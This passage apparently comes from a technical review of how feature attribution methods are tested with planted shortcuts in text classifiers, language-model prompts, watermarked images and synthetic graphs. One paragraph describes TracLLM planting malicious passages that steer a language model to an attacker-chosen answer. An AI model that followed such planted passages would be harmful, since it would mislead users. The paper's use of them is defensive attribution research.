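On BERT, the gradient norm was the best method for nearly every combination of dataset and shortcut, with a precision of 0.99 or higher on seven of the nine. On the LSTM, it found only about half of the words in two-word shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

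With the LSTM, gradient times input always found the simplest shortcut, a single token, but its precision fell to 0.35 on a harder one, the token in context. A reader would have had to go through an average of 212 words in its ranking to find both words of that shortcut, compared with 161 in a random ranking. This suggests that the method often gave one of the two words a strongly negative score, which put it near the bottom.

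The difference between the two gradient rows comes from a step that papers often leave out. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which the evaluator has to reduce to one score. Suppose the gradient is (3, −3) for one word and (1, 1) for another, and both embeddings are (1, 1):

| Reduction | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
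| L2 norm | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Multiply by the embedding and add up | 0 | 2 |

The norm ranks the first word highest because the output is very sensitive to its embedding. The mean measures the effect of raising all the embedding's numbers by the same amount, a change with no particular meaning in language, and here the two parts cancel. However, the norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction.

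Other settings had less consistent effects. On the single-token shortcut in IMDB, replacing the zero reference with BERT's mask token raised the precision of Integrated Gradients from 0.59 to 0.99, but explaining the probability instead of the raw output lowered it to 0.80. Increasing the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 changed little. LIME needed about 1,000 altered copies of each text. On the toxic comments, using that many instead of 100 raised its single-token precision on BERT from 0.67 to 0.98.

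These figures come from one training run per network, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The larger differences still show that a result for "Integrated Gradients" or "the gradient" means little unless the settings are given.

### The network may use only one word of the pair

For a single token, the accuracy checks are fairly strong. A network could ignore #0 and choose class 0 whenever #1 is absent, and it would classify every altered text correctly. But it would also put every unaltered review in class 0 and get only half of them right, which the accuracy check on unaltered reviews would reveal. That check is weaker for the toxic comments, because calling every unaltered comment non-toxic is right 91% of the time, and the ordinary networks reached only about 93%.

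For pairs of words, accuracy cannot separate several different rules. Each of these would pass both checks:

- Use #0 or #1 if either is present, ignore "contoken", and otherwise judge the sentiment.
- If "contoken" is present, choose class 1 if #1 is there too and class 0 if it isn't. Otherwise, judge the sentiment.
- For the ordered pair, use whichever of #0 and #1 comes first and ignore the rest of the text.

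The checks miss these rules because every altered test text contains the whole shortcut and no unaltered one contains any of it. Bastings and colleagues note that in the ordered pair the first word "gives away" the label. A network that follows the last rule uses only one word, so an attribution that ranks the second word low is correct but has a precision of only 0.5. A network that follows the second rule classifies a text with "contoken" and #0 by the absence of #1, which scores on the words present cannot express.

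The LSTM's gradient norm had a precision of 0.50 to 0.56 on all six combinations of a dataset and a two-word shortcut, which is what a faithful attribution would get if the network used only one of the words. But LIME, which relies on removing words, found both words often enough to reach 0.66 to 0.85 on the same networks, so the other word probably had some effect in many texts. Training also discouraged one-word rules, since they give wrong answers on real texts that contain one shortcut word and kept their original class. However, the tests didn't measure how well the networks handled such texts.

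A more direct check would be to delete one shortcut word at a time from texts whose own sentiment contradicts the shortcut. If the network follows the intended token-in-context rule, deleting either word should return the prediction to the class that matches the text's own sentiment. Bastings and colleagues tested contradictory texts and got very similar results, but they always used the complete shortcut.

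*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) plants actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews for a large language model and intervenes on the model's internal parts. Early layers add information to the representation of the name. Later attention heads, which move information between words, then attend to the name and change the prediction. A new attribution method based on those heads separates shortcut names from other words better than the baselines do. The interventions provide causal evidence for the ground-truth label, but the new method has an advantage because it came from the same analysis.

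### One decisive example in a prompt

Large language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, so an evaluator can plant evidence without retraining the model. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, wrote prompts in which all the examples but one fit two rules. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule might be to add two letters or to double them. The remaining example, "vvv" to "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two, so the model must turn "i" into "iii" rather than "ii". That example is the ground truth, and an attribution method passes if it gives the example the highest total score, or one of the two highest.

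They tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on six tasks, including a simple lookup task. The plain gradient norm usually beat gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients was the worst of the gradient methods, much as on BERT. No method worked reliably across tasks and models. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model which example was most informative worked better on larger models but worse on longer prompts.

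Erasing one example at a time did best overall, as the design favours it, but it still often missed the planted example. To find out why, Ye and colleagues removed that example and tested the smallest model again. In a task where the rule was either to pick the letter in a fixed position or to pick the odd one out, the model still gave the right answer 98% of the time when position was the rule, but only 0.5% of the time when it wasn't. The model picked by position by default, so it needed the planted example only when the other rule applied. Erasure ranked the planted example first in 56% of the questions in this task and 50% in two other tasks with equally strong defaults, which is close to the half of the questions in which the default was wrong.

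The model answered every question in the evaluation correctly, so accuracy again could not be used to tell whether it relied on the planted evidence. If the model would have answered correctly without that evidence, a low attribution score for the supposedly decisive example may be correct.

### Planted passages and redundant evidence

With long prompts, evaluators often score whole passages instead of words. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) planted malicious passages that make a language model give an answer chosen by an attacker, then tested whether attribution could find them. The attacker's answer is good evidence that the model used at least one planted passage, because the other passages don't support it.

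They explain why two simple scores fail. If one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone supports the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie". Removing one passage at a time has the redundancy problem of the OR example, for instance when two passages both give the release date of a television series. Suppose the probability of the output is 0.9 with enough evidence and 0.1 without it. Each of the two passages then gets these scores:

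| Score | Both passages needed | Either passage is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with this passage alone | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fall in probability without this passage | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average of the largest 20% of gains | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An irrelevant passage on its own would also score 0.1 in the first row, so that score can't identify two passages that work together. The Shapley value handles both cases but takes a lot of computation for hundreds of passages. Wang and colleagues therefore score groups of passages, keep the best groups, split them and repeat. They also replace the Shapley average with the average in the last row, which makes important passages stand out more. However, the scores no longer add up to the total increase in probability. In the example they sum to 1.6, although the evidence raised the probability by only 0.8.

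TracLLM found 89% of the passages that one attack had planted in a question-answering dataset. This figure is a share of all the planted passages, but when an attacker plants several that say the same thing, the model may need only some of them.

Planted evidence is less convincing if the model could have answered without it. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 prompts by joining an irrelevant story to a science passage and a question that the passage answers. Two other language models marked the words that support the answer, and the words both marked became the ground truth. The score is the attribution on those words minus the attribution on the story, computed for the first word of the answer. In the paper's example, the question is where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. A language model can answer "leaves" from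 its training data, so a correct answer doesn't show that it used the passage. The passage also always comes after the story, which favours any method that gives more credit to later words.

The scores in each attribution sum to 1 and HETA's are never negative, so its result cannot exceed 1. But Pramanik and colleagues report results of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA on four models. Those figures can't be the quantity that the paper defines, so they can't be used as evidence that HETA beats the nine other methods.

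### When the answer follows a chain of reasoning

A classifier outputs one number, but a language model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. Each word depends on the prompt and all the words already written. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. They hid several facts in a long text and had the language model Qwen-3 8B retrieve them. They then attributed the final answer to everything before it and counted how many of the planted words were among the 10% of prompt words with the highest attribution scores.

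The attribution recovered 26% of the evidence when the model answered directly and less than 10% when it reasoned first, although both answers were correct. Choosing 10% of the words at random would recover 10% of the evidence on average, so the attribution was useless for finding the evidence when the model reasoned first. As the reasoning got longer, the share of the attribution that went to the reasoning rose from about 80% to over 90%.

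The answer depends directly on the reasoning, so crediting the reasoning isn't wrong, but someone who wants to know which part of the prompt led to the answer also needs the prompt's indirect influence through the reasoning. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, link each generated piece of text to the prompt and to all earlier generated text, then add up the influence along the paths. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, does something similar in a few passes. It attributes the answer, then attributes the reasoning words in proportion to the credit they received, and adds the results.

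Suppose the answer gets 6% of its credit from fact A, 4% from fact B and 90% from the reasoning, and the reasoning gets 20% of its credit from A and 80% from B. The totals are

A: 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

B: 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.76

The direct scores alone would have ranked A above B.

Another option is to explain the whole response at once. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add up the log-probabilities of all the words in the response, each given the prompt and the preceding words. They then mask the relevant part of the prompt, keep the response fixed, and divide the change in this sum among the masked words. The choice of which output words to include can decide the result. For example, if the response is "K is 42, so the answer is 42", masking the prompt might lower the probability of the first "42" from 0.9 to 0.001, a change of 6.8 in log-probability. The probability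 of the second "42" might fall only from 0.99 to 0.98, a change of 0.01, because the model can copy it from the first. An evaluator who explained only the final answer would therefore find almost no effect of the prompt.

### The same evidence, opposite rankings

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the examples that Pan and colleagues had released, using the same model. In one task, the prompt contains chains of assignments such as A = 7, B = A, C = B, and the ground-truth label marks the assignments along the chain in question. Both papers report how much of the marked text is among the top 10%:

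| Method | Pan and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | 13.6% | 81.2% |
| AttnLRP | 21.2% | 83.4% |
| FlashTrace | 69.8% | 72.4% |
| DeltaTrace | not tested | 93.8% |

FlashTrace did far better than the two older methods in one evaluation and worse than both in the other. Both evaluations used the same model and planted evidence, so the difference must come from how the researchers ran or scored the methods. Liang and colleagues attributed only the answer words, ranked only words in the body of the passage, and ran FlashTrace with three passes through the reasoning instead of one. On the retrieval tasks, however, the two papers' figures for the older methods agree.

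Those retrieval tasks get harder when the model has to look up more facts. DeltaTrace recovered 67% of the planted text when the question asked for two keys, but only 14% when it asked for eight. With eight keys, the other six methods recovered less than 8%, which is worse than random selection, so they scored other parts of the prompt above the planted text. Even a faithful method might not reach 100%, since the label marks the whole planted sentence and the model may need only the key and its value.

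A removal test on the same examples ranked the methods differently. When the question asked for two, four or eight keys, FlashTrace did better than DeltaTrace, although DeltaTrace had recovered more of the planted text in all three cases. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP was the best of seven methods at recovering the supporting sentences and the worst on the removal test. The recovery score for these questions ranks whole sentences and lets the method select up to 30% of the text, while the removal test ranks single words, so a method that finds the right sentence but the wrong words in it can do well on recovery and badly on removal.

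## A control experiment with watermarks

One well-known success of feature attribution involves a watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, applied LRP to an accurate image classifier built with Fisher vectors, a technique common before deep networks became dominant. In some horse photographs, LRP assigned most of the importance to a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had such a tag, which no one had noticed until then.

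A tag stands out from the photograph around it, so an attribution map might highlight it even in a model that had learned nothing about it. The map alone may therefore not have been enough to show what this classifier had learned, although the story is often taken as evidence that maps can do this. Lapuschkin and colleagues' conclusion about the classifier is well supported because they had better evidence than the map. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". They also had an informal control, a deep network whose maps highlighted the horse and rider and whose decision barely changed without the tag.

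### Three kinds of network, one set of photographs

In February 2026, a team that included all three authors of XAI-TRIS tested what a highlighted watermark shows. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128×128 pixels, and prepared a translucent watermark with a logo and text that covers 12% of the pixels. They then trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the data:

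- **Confounded.** The watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **Balanced.** It is on half of the dogs and half of the cats.
- **No watermark.** It is on none of the photographs.

The table gives the networks' AUROC for telling cats from dogs. The watermark's position varied from photograph to photograph.

| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | Test data without watermarks |
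|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Balanced | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

A classifier that looked only at the watermark would score 0.80 on the confounded data and 0.50 on the balanced data. The networks trained on confounded data scored 0.92 when the watermark predicted the class and 0.79 when it didn't, so they had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. The scores of the networks trained on balanced data hardly changed.

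The team then computed attributions for the same 1,440 test photographs twice, once with the watermark on all of them and once with it on none. They measured the watermark's relative importance, defined as the average absolute attribution of its pixels divided by the average over the whole image. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a value of 1 means it receives 12% of the total absolute attribution, and a value of 2 means it receives 24%.

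### Why a watermark might get a high score

The team considered five explanations, four of which make different predictions about the marked photographs:

| Explanation | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness: the watermark predicts the class | High | Low | Low |
| Suppression: the network cancels the watermark to see the animal better | High | High | Low |
| Novelty: the watermark is unlike the training data | Low | Low | High |
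| Salience: the watermark stands out from the photograph | High | High | High |

The fifth explanation is a catch-all for any other property that the experiment did not control.

The next table gives the relative importance on marked photographs, averaged over cats and dogs, with the watermark in a fixed position. Gradient SHAP approximates SHAP values using gradients. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are variants of LRP, and LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions differently.

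| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

On unmarked photographs, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2. All five methods therefore assigned extra importance to the watermark in all three kinds of network, and the most in networks trained without it. The Laplace edge filter, which does not use the network, scored 1.7 on the marked photographs.

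The presence of a watermark explained between 42% and 72% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method and the networks compared. Whether the networks were trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2% or 3%. The team concluded that salience was the main cause, although they did not completely rule out informativeness and novelty.

The figure of 2% to 3% makes the effect of training look smaller than it was, because it combines marked photographs with unmarked ones, on which the two kinds of network scored almost the same. The published means and standard errors imply that on marked photographs alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains roughly 9% to 19% of the variation. The methods did respond to what the networks had learned, but too weakly for someone to notice from a single map. With Integrated Gradients, the average scores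 differed by less than 0.2, while the scores of individual photographs typically differed from their average by more than that.

### Reversing the colour scale

A watermark can stand out because its pixels are bright or because its edges are sharp. To separate the two, the team repeated the experiment with an inverted scale, on which 0 is the lightest value and 1 the darkest. Inverting the scale preserves the information in the pictures and the magnitude of the edge filter's output. The retrained networks were about as accurate as the originals.

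The attributions changed a lot. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, in all three kinds of network. Integrated Gradients did so in the confounded and balanced networks but showed no visible shift in the third kind. Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermarked area more importance.

A model with one pixel shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is 0.1x, where x is the pixel's brightness, and a watermark raises x from 0.3 to 0.8. Gradient times input gives the pixel an attribution of 0.03 without the watermark and 0.08 with it. On the inverted scale, the pixel's value is z = 1 − x, so the same output is 0.1 − 0.1z, and the watermark lowers z from 0.7 to 0.2. The attribution is then −0.07 without the watermark and −0.02 with it. The watermark raises the output by 0.05 on both scales, but it makes the absolute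 attribution larger on the original scale and smaller on the inverted one.

The reversal therefore comes partly from the reference input. A reference of zero means black on the usual scale and white on the inverted one, so a bright watermark is far from the reference on the usual scale and close to it on the inverted one. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP both multiply gradients by the distance from the reference, and LRP-ε behaves much like gradient times input in networks of this kind. The experiment shows that these methods' maps depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of whether zero means black or white, which is a serious problem for anyone reading them. But "salience" is a loose name for the cause, since the watermark is equally conspicuous to a viewer on both scales.

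A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with colours encoded as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, the team darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The networks trained on the confounded version relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data.

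Darkness and brightness were equally useful clues in the confounded data, so a method that measures informativeness should give the lightness channel similar importance in dark and bright photographs. But four of the five methods gave it more importance in bright photographs and less in dark ones, regardless of how the networks had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright photographs when the networks had learned the shortcut, and showed no notable difference in the other networks.

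### A network can react to something it never learned

The team argues that attributions mostly reflect properties of the test image and are largely independent of the model. The networks trained without watermarks complicate this argument. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on unmarked photographs to 0.85 on the balanced data and 0.84 on the confounded data, and it fell similarly with inverted colours. The watermark must have changed some of their outputs, so a map that highlights it may correctly describe the prediction.

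The one-pixel model's weight of 0.1 might come from training on ordinary photographs, but brightening the pixel still raises the output. An attribution method that reports this effect is right about the output, even though the model has learned nothing about watermarks. A method that attributes the balanced networks' output to the watermark's pixels is also right if those networks use the pixels as suppressor variables.

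AUROC can't show how much each network relied on the watermark in a particular photograph, because it depends only on how the photographs rank. A more direct test would add the watermark to one photograph at a time, record the change in each network's output, and check whether the attributions change in proportion. If the attributions rose just as much when the output stayed the same, this would be stronger evidence that they describe the image and not the network.

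Taking absolute values may also have hidden some differences between the networks. Suppose four watermark pixels score 3, −3, 2 and −2 in one network and 1, 1, 1 and 1 in another. The average absolute score is 2.5 in the first network and 1 in the second, but the pixels all support the same class only in the second. If we average before taking the absolute value, the averages are 0 and 1.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, averaged in this second way and got a more favourable result. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with watermarks on a varying proportion of the zebras, and tested them on the same set of photographs, all watermarked. They divided each photograph into named parts, such as eyes, mane and watermark, and ranked the parts by average LRP score. The watermark's rank depended on the training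 data, and the signal was clear once about 15% of the training zebras had watermarks. Accuracy barely changed until the proportion passed 25%, so the shortcut was visible in the maps at a lower proportion than in the accuracy figures.

This result suggests that keeping the signs helps, but the two experiments also used different networks and compared the watermark with different things. Hinns and Martens put watermarks only on zebras, so the more watermarks a training set contained, the better they predicted the class. Without networks trained on equal numbers of marked horses and marked zebras, we can't tell whether the watermark's rank rose because it predicted the class or because it appeared often in training.

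The results may also not extend to other attribution methods. The team tested five methods based on gradients or propagation, with default settings, on small convolutional networks. They did not test Grad-CAM, LIME or plain gradients. Yang and Kim's model contrast score is a similar control, because the pasted objects give no information about the class in one of their two networks. Grad-CAM did well on it, so at least one method can distinguish large informative objects from equally conspicuous uninformative ones.

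### What a control does to a benchmark score

In the published averages for Integrated Gradients, adding the watermark raised its relative importance by 0.74 in the confounded networks and by 0.65 in the balanced networks, so the control accounts for 88% of the rise. With LRP-αβ, the rises were 1.02 and 0.72, so the control accounts for 71%. A researcher who tested only the confounded networks would have counted the whole rise as detection of the shortcut.

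Adebayo and colleagues had used control networks in their 2022 study of planted hospital tags. They measured each map's structural similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the score first for networks that relied on the tag, then for networks that did not.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
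| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

For dogs, gradient maps looked more like the ideal map in the control networks, which did not rely on the tag, than in the networks that did. This undermines the scores for dogs, which otherwise look like the best evidence that the methods work.

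Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that structural similarity is hard to interpret. In their simulation, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map. They instead measured how well a classifier could guess from a single Integrated Gradients map whether a network relied on a planted artifact. For each of three artifacts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, and tested the classifier on networks it had not seen. Random guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset of simple shapes and at least 98% of the time on another.

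The classifier also did better than chance on images from other classes that did not contain the artifact, although their maps showed no obvious sign of the shortcut. This is good evidence that the maps are not nearly independent of the network. But the classifier was trained on 140 networks whose reliance on the artifact was already known, and an engineer auditing one network has no such collection. The comparison networks were also trained on clean data, so the classifier may have detected exposure to the artifact during training rather than reliance on it. Testing a third group of networks, trained with the artifact equally common in every class, would distinguish between these possibilities.

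A similar control would help interpret the results on artifacts planted in photographs. SHAP gave larger watermarks a larger share of the attribution in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, and the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested highlighted tags and stripes but not blur. The methods might detect shortcuts only when the shortcuts are easy to see, or they might highlight anything easy to see. To find out which, an evaluator could train a second set of networks on the original class labels, with the artifact placed at random, and subtract their scores from those of the first set. The second set needs the original labels because a network given both random labels and random watermarks would have nothing to learn.

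The watermark team also recommends matching a planted feature's brightness and contrast to its surroundings. If an artificial lesion is brighter than the tissue around it, a method can look good just by highlighting contrast. Matching would make the benchmark harder to pass this way, but the benchmark would still need a control, since the feature might differ from its surroundings in ways nobody thought to match.

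*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which tests heatmaps for detectors of AI-generated images, also argues for a stricter comparison, with the best trivial control rather than a random map, which is too easy to beat. Its results for the heatmaps were negative, but it limits that conclusion to its own task, where the evidence is a texture spread across the image.

Control networks can also help find shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions of an image by attribution and compares the ranking with that of a second network, trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. If the two rankings agree, the first network may be using the attribute as a shortcut, or both maps may just highlight the same conspicuous regions. The method therefore includes a reference network, trained for the original task on data in which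 the attribute is roughly balanced, and removes the agreement that this network's map can explain. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses the same three kinds of network and groups the resulting maps to find patterns that recur across images.

Both methods remove the shared agreement with a partial correlation. If r is the correlation between the audited network's ranking and the attribute network's, and a and b are their correlations with the reference ranking, the result is

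(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With r = 0.7, a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.22/0.48, or 0.46, so some agreement remains. With r = 0.48, it is zero, and the apparent sign of a shortcut disappears. But an auditor has to know which attribute to balance when training the reference network, so these methods can only test a shortcut that someone already suspects. A tag that nobody has noticed, like the one in the horse photographs, would probably be just as common in the reference network's training data.

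## Planted patterns in graphs

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule or the papers and references in a citation network. A graph neural network makes predictions by passing messages between neighbouring nodes. Each node starts with a list of numbers, such as a code for an atom's chemical element. In each round, every node adds or averages its neighbours' numbers and combines the result with its own. After three rounds, a node's numbers depend on everything up to three steps away. The network can then classify a single node, or add up the numbers of all the nodes to classify the whole graph. An attribution gives a score to each node or edge.

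### Houses on a random graph

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attribution method and a set of tests for it. The method gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to keep their total small while preserving the network's prediction.

The best-known test, BA-Shapes, starts with a random graph of 300 nodes. Ying and colleagues attached 80 "houses" to it, each with five nodes and six edges (a square with a triangle on top), and added some random edges as noise. The network has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. Tree-Cycles attaches rings of six nodes to a tree, and Tree-Grid attaches 3×3 grids. The pattern's edges are the ground truth, and a good attribution ranks them above all other edges.

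GNNExplainer beat a gradient method and attention weights by 17.1% on average, and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid. Ying and colleagues made its explanations the same size as the known answer, a size that someone explaining an ordinary network wouldn't know. Tests of this kind spread anyway, and *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) still calls synthetic graphs with known answers the "de-facto" standard for methods that explain node classifications. These tests all assume that the trained network uses the whole planted pattern.

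### Counting edges instead of finding the house

A related dataset, BA2Motif, shows how that assumption can fail. Each graph has a random base with either a five-node house or a five-node ring attached, and the network has to predict which. Suppose the base has 20 nodes and 19 edges, and one more edge attaches the pattern. A graph with a ring then has 19 + 1 + 5 = 25 edges, and a graph with a house has 19 + 1 + 6 = 26. Both graphs have 25 nodes, so the average degree (the average number of neighbours per node) is 2 × 25/25 = 2.00 with a ring and 2 × 26/25 = 2.08 with a house.

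A network can use this difference in one round of messages. If every node starts with the value 1 and adds up its neighbours' values, the result is its degree. The total over the graph is 50 with a ring and 52 with a house, so a cutoff of 51 separates the classes. Every edge adds 2 to the total, so a correct attribution gives every edge the same credit. The six edges of the house together get 6/26 of the credit, or 23%, and the AUROC against the planted label is 0.5, no better than chance.

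Trained networks seem to do something similar. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found that average degree separates the classes perfectly in BA2Motif and in two of three other common datasets. They trained three architectures, all of which reached 100% accuracy. They then scored Integrated Gradients and CAM, which splits the network's output into one contribution per node, against two labels. One marks the planted pattern. The other marks nodes with more than three neighbours, which push the average up. The table gives the AUROC on BA2Motif:

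| Network | Method | Planted pattern | Nodes with many neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph echo state network | Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| | CAM | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Graph isomorphism network | Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| | CAM | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Graph convolution | Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| | CAM | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Both methods look mediocre on the echo state network, whose message-passing weights stay at their random starting values, when scored against the planted label, but perfect when scored against the degree label. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that this network relied on degree and that the other two mostly relied on the planted patterns, although on this dataset the graph convolution network also fits the degree label better than the planted one.

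The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from the attribution methods themselves. Fontanesi and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based scores can be biased towards nodes with many neighbours when the node features carry no information. A more direct check would be to add one edge to the base of a ring graph. That raises the average degree to 2.08 without creating a house, so a network that relies on degree should change its prediction.

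### Five faults in the comparison

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) identifies five faults that can make a comparison with planted labels misleading: evidence carried by a default class, redundant evidence, trivially correct explanations, poorly trained networks, and architectures that cannot use the labelled evidence.

A network with two classes needs evidence for only one of them. In BA2Motif, it can look for a house and answer "ring" by default when it finds none. Suppose its output is 2 if there is a house and 0 otherwise, minus a constant of 1. The output for a ring graph is then −1, which comes entirely from the constant. Deleting the ring doesn't change the output, so a correct attribution gives the ring's edges no credit. But if the benchmark labels the ring as the right explanation, that attribution is scored as a failure. An evaluator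 can check for a default class by deleting the pattern and seeing whether the prediction stays the same. Scoring only the class that requires evidence avoids the problem.

The redundancy in the OR example can also occur within a single pattern. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that either the square or the triangle of a house leads to the right prediction nearly as reliably as the whole house. It proposes searching for the most compact pattern on which a particular network still gives a confident prediction, and using that as the label, which makes the label model-side instead of data-side. But the search depends on the network's response to fragments of a graph, which may differ from its training data as much as a photograph with grey patches differs from an ordinary one.

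An explanation is trivial if a rule that ignores the neural network can produce it. For example, if a house is attached to the base graph by one edge at a bottom corner, we can explain the prediction for its top node by ranking edges by their distance from that node. The first five edges all belong to the house, and the floor of the house and the edge to the base tie for sixth. If we break the tie at random, the top six edges include 92% of the label on average, so an attribution method should have to beat this rule.

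A poorly trained network may not use the pattern, even if its overall accuracy is high. In BA-Shapes, only 80 of the 700 nodes are the tops of houses, so a network that misclassifies every top can still be 89% accurate. *GraphFramEx* (2022) lists accuracy ranges for the networks that earlier papers explained. Several ranges start between 84% and 86%, and one starts at 48%.

Finally, the architecture may be unable to use the labelled evidence. In a ring of six nodes, each node is three steps from the one opposite, so a network with two rounds of messages cannot use two of the ring's six edges when it classifies a node. More rounds don't always help. If all nodes start with the same numbers, a message-passing network cannot tell a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node in both has two identical neighbours. In that case, the network could not detect a triangle that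 the labels mark as evidence.

The code that Faber and colleagues released runs three replacement tests, called infection, community and saturation. An infection task can avoid most of these faults. In this task, some nodes are infected, and a node's class is the number of steps from the nearest infected node. If we keep only nodes with a single shortest path from an infected node, a node three steps away has exactly three edges that establish its class. Removing any of them changes the right answer, and the node's many other nearby edges aren't on the path. The evaluator still has to check that the network is accurate and has at least three rounds of messages. Nodes that no infection can reach could still form a default class, so the evaluator should leave them out.

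### GraphXAI's generator

ShapeGGen, a generator of artificial graphs, is the main attempt to fix the older tests. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) released it as part of the GraphXAI software library. ShapeGGen starts with about 1,200 small graphs, each grown around a house, and links them so that every node has one or two houses touching its immediate neighbourhood. That number determines the node's class. The ground-truth label marks all house nodes within the network's reach, which is three steps in the paper's experiments.

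Agarwal and colleagues overstate their case when they present these labels as free of redundant evidence, trivial answers and weak networks. Four of the eleven node features also depend on the class, so a network can use them in place of the houses. A network could also look for signs of a second house and otherwise choose the one-house class. Their label includes houses three steps away that don't affect the node's class. No generator can guarantee an accurate network, and in their standard graph, always choosing the larger class is right 67% of the time.

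They compared eight methods, including the familiar ones as well as PGExplainer, which trains a small network to predict edge weights; PGM-Explainer, which disturbs node features and fits a statistical model to the results; and SubgraphX, which searches for a connected piece of the graph with a high Shapley value. They kept the top 25% of nodes from each attribution and computed the Jaccard index, the number of nodes in both the selection and the label divided by the number in either. They also measured, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1, how much the network's output changed when only the selected features kept their values.

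The table gives both scores for the house graph and for real molecules, where the task is to detect benzene rings. Higher is better for overlap, and lower is better for change.

| Method | Houses: overlap | Houses: change | Benzene: overlap | Benzene: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
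| Guided Backprop | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| PGExplainer | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| SubgraphX | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

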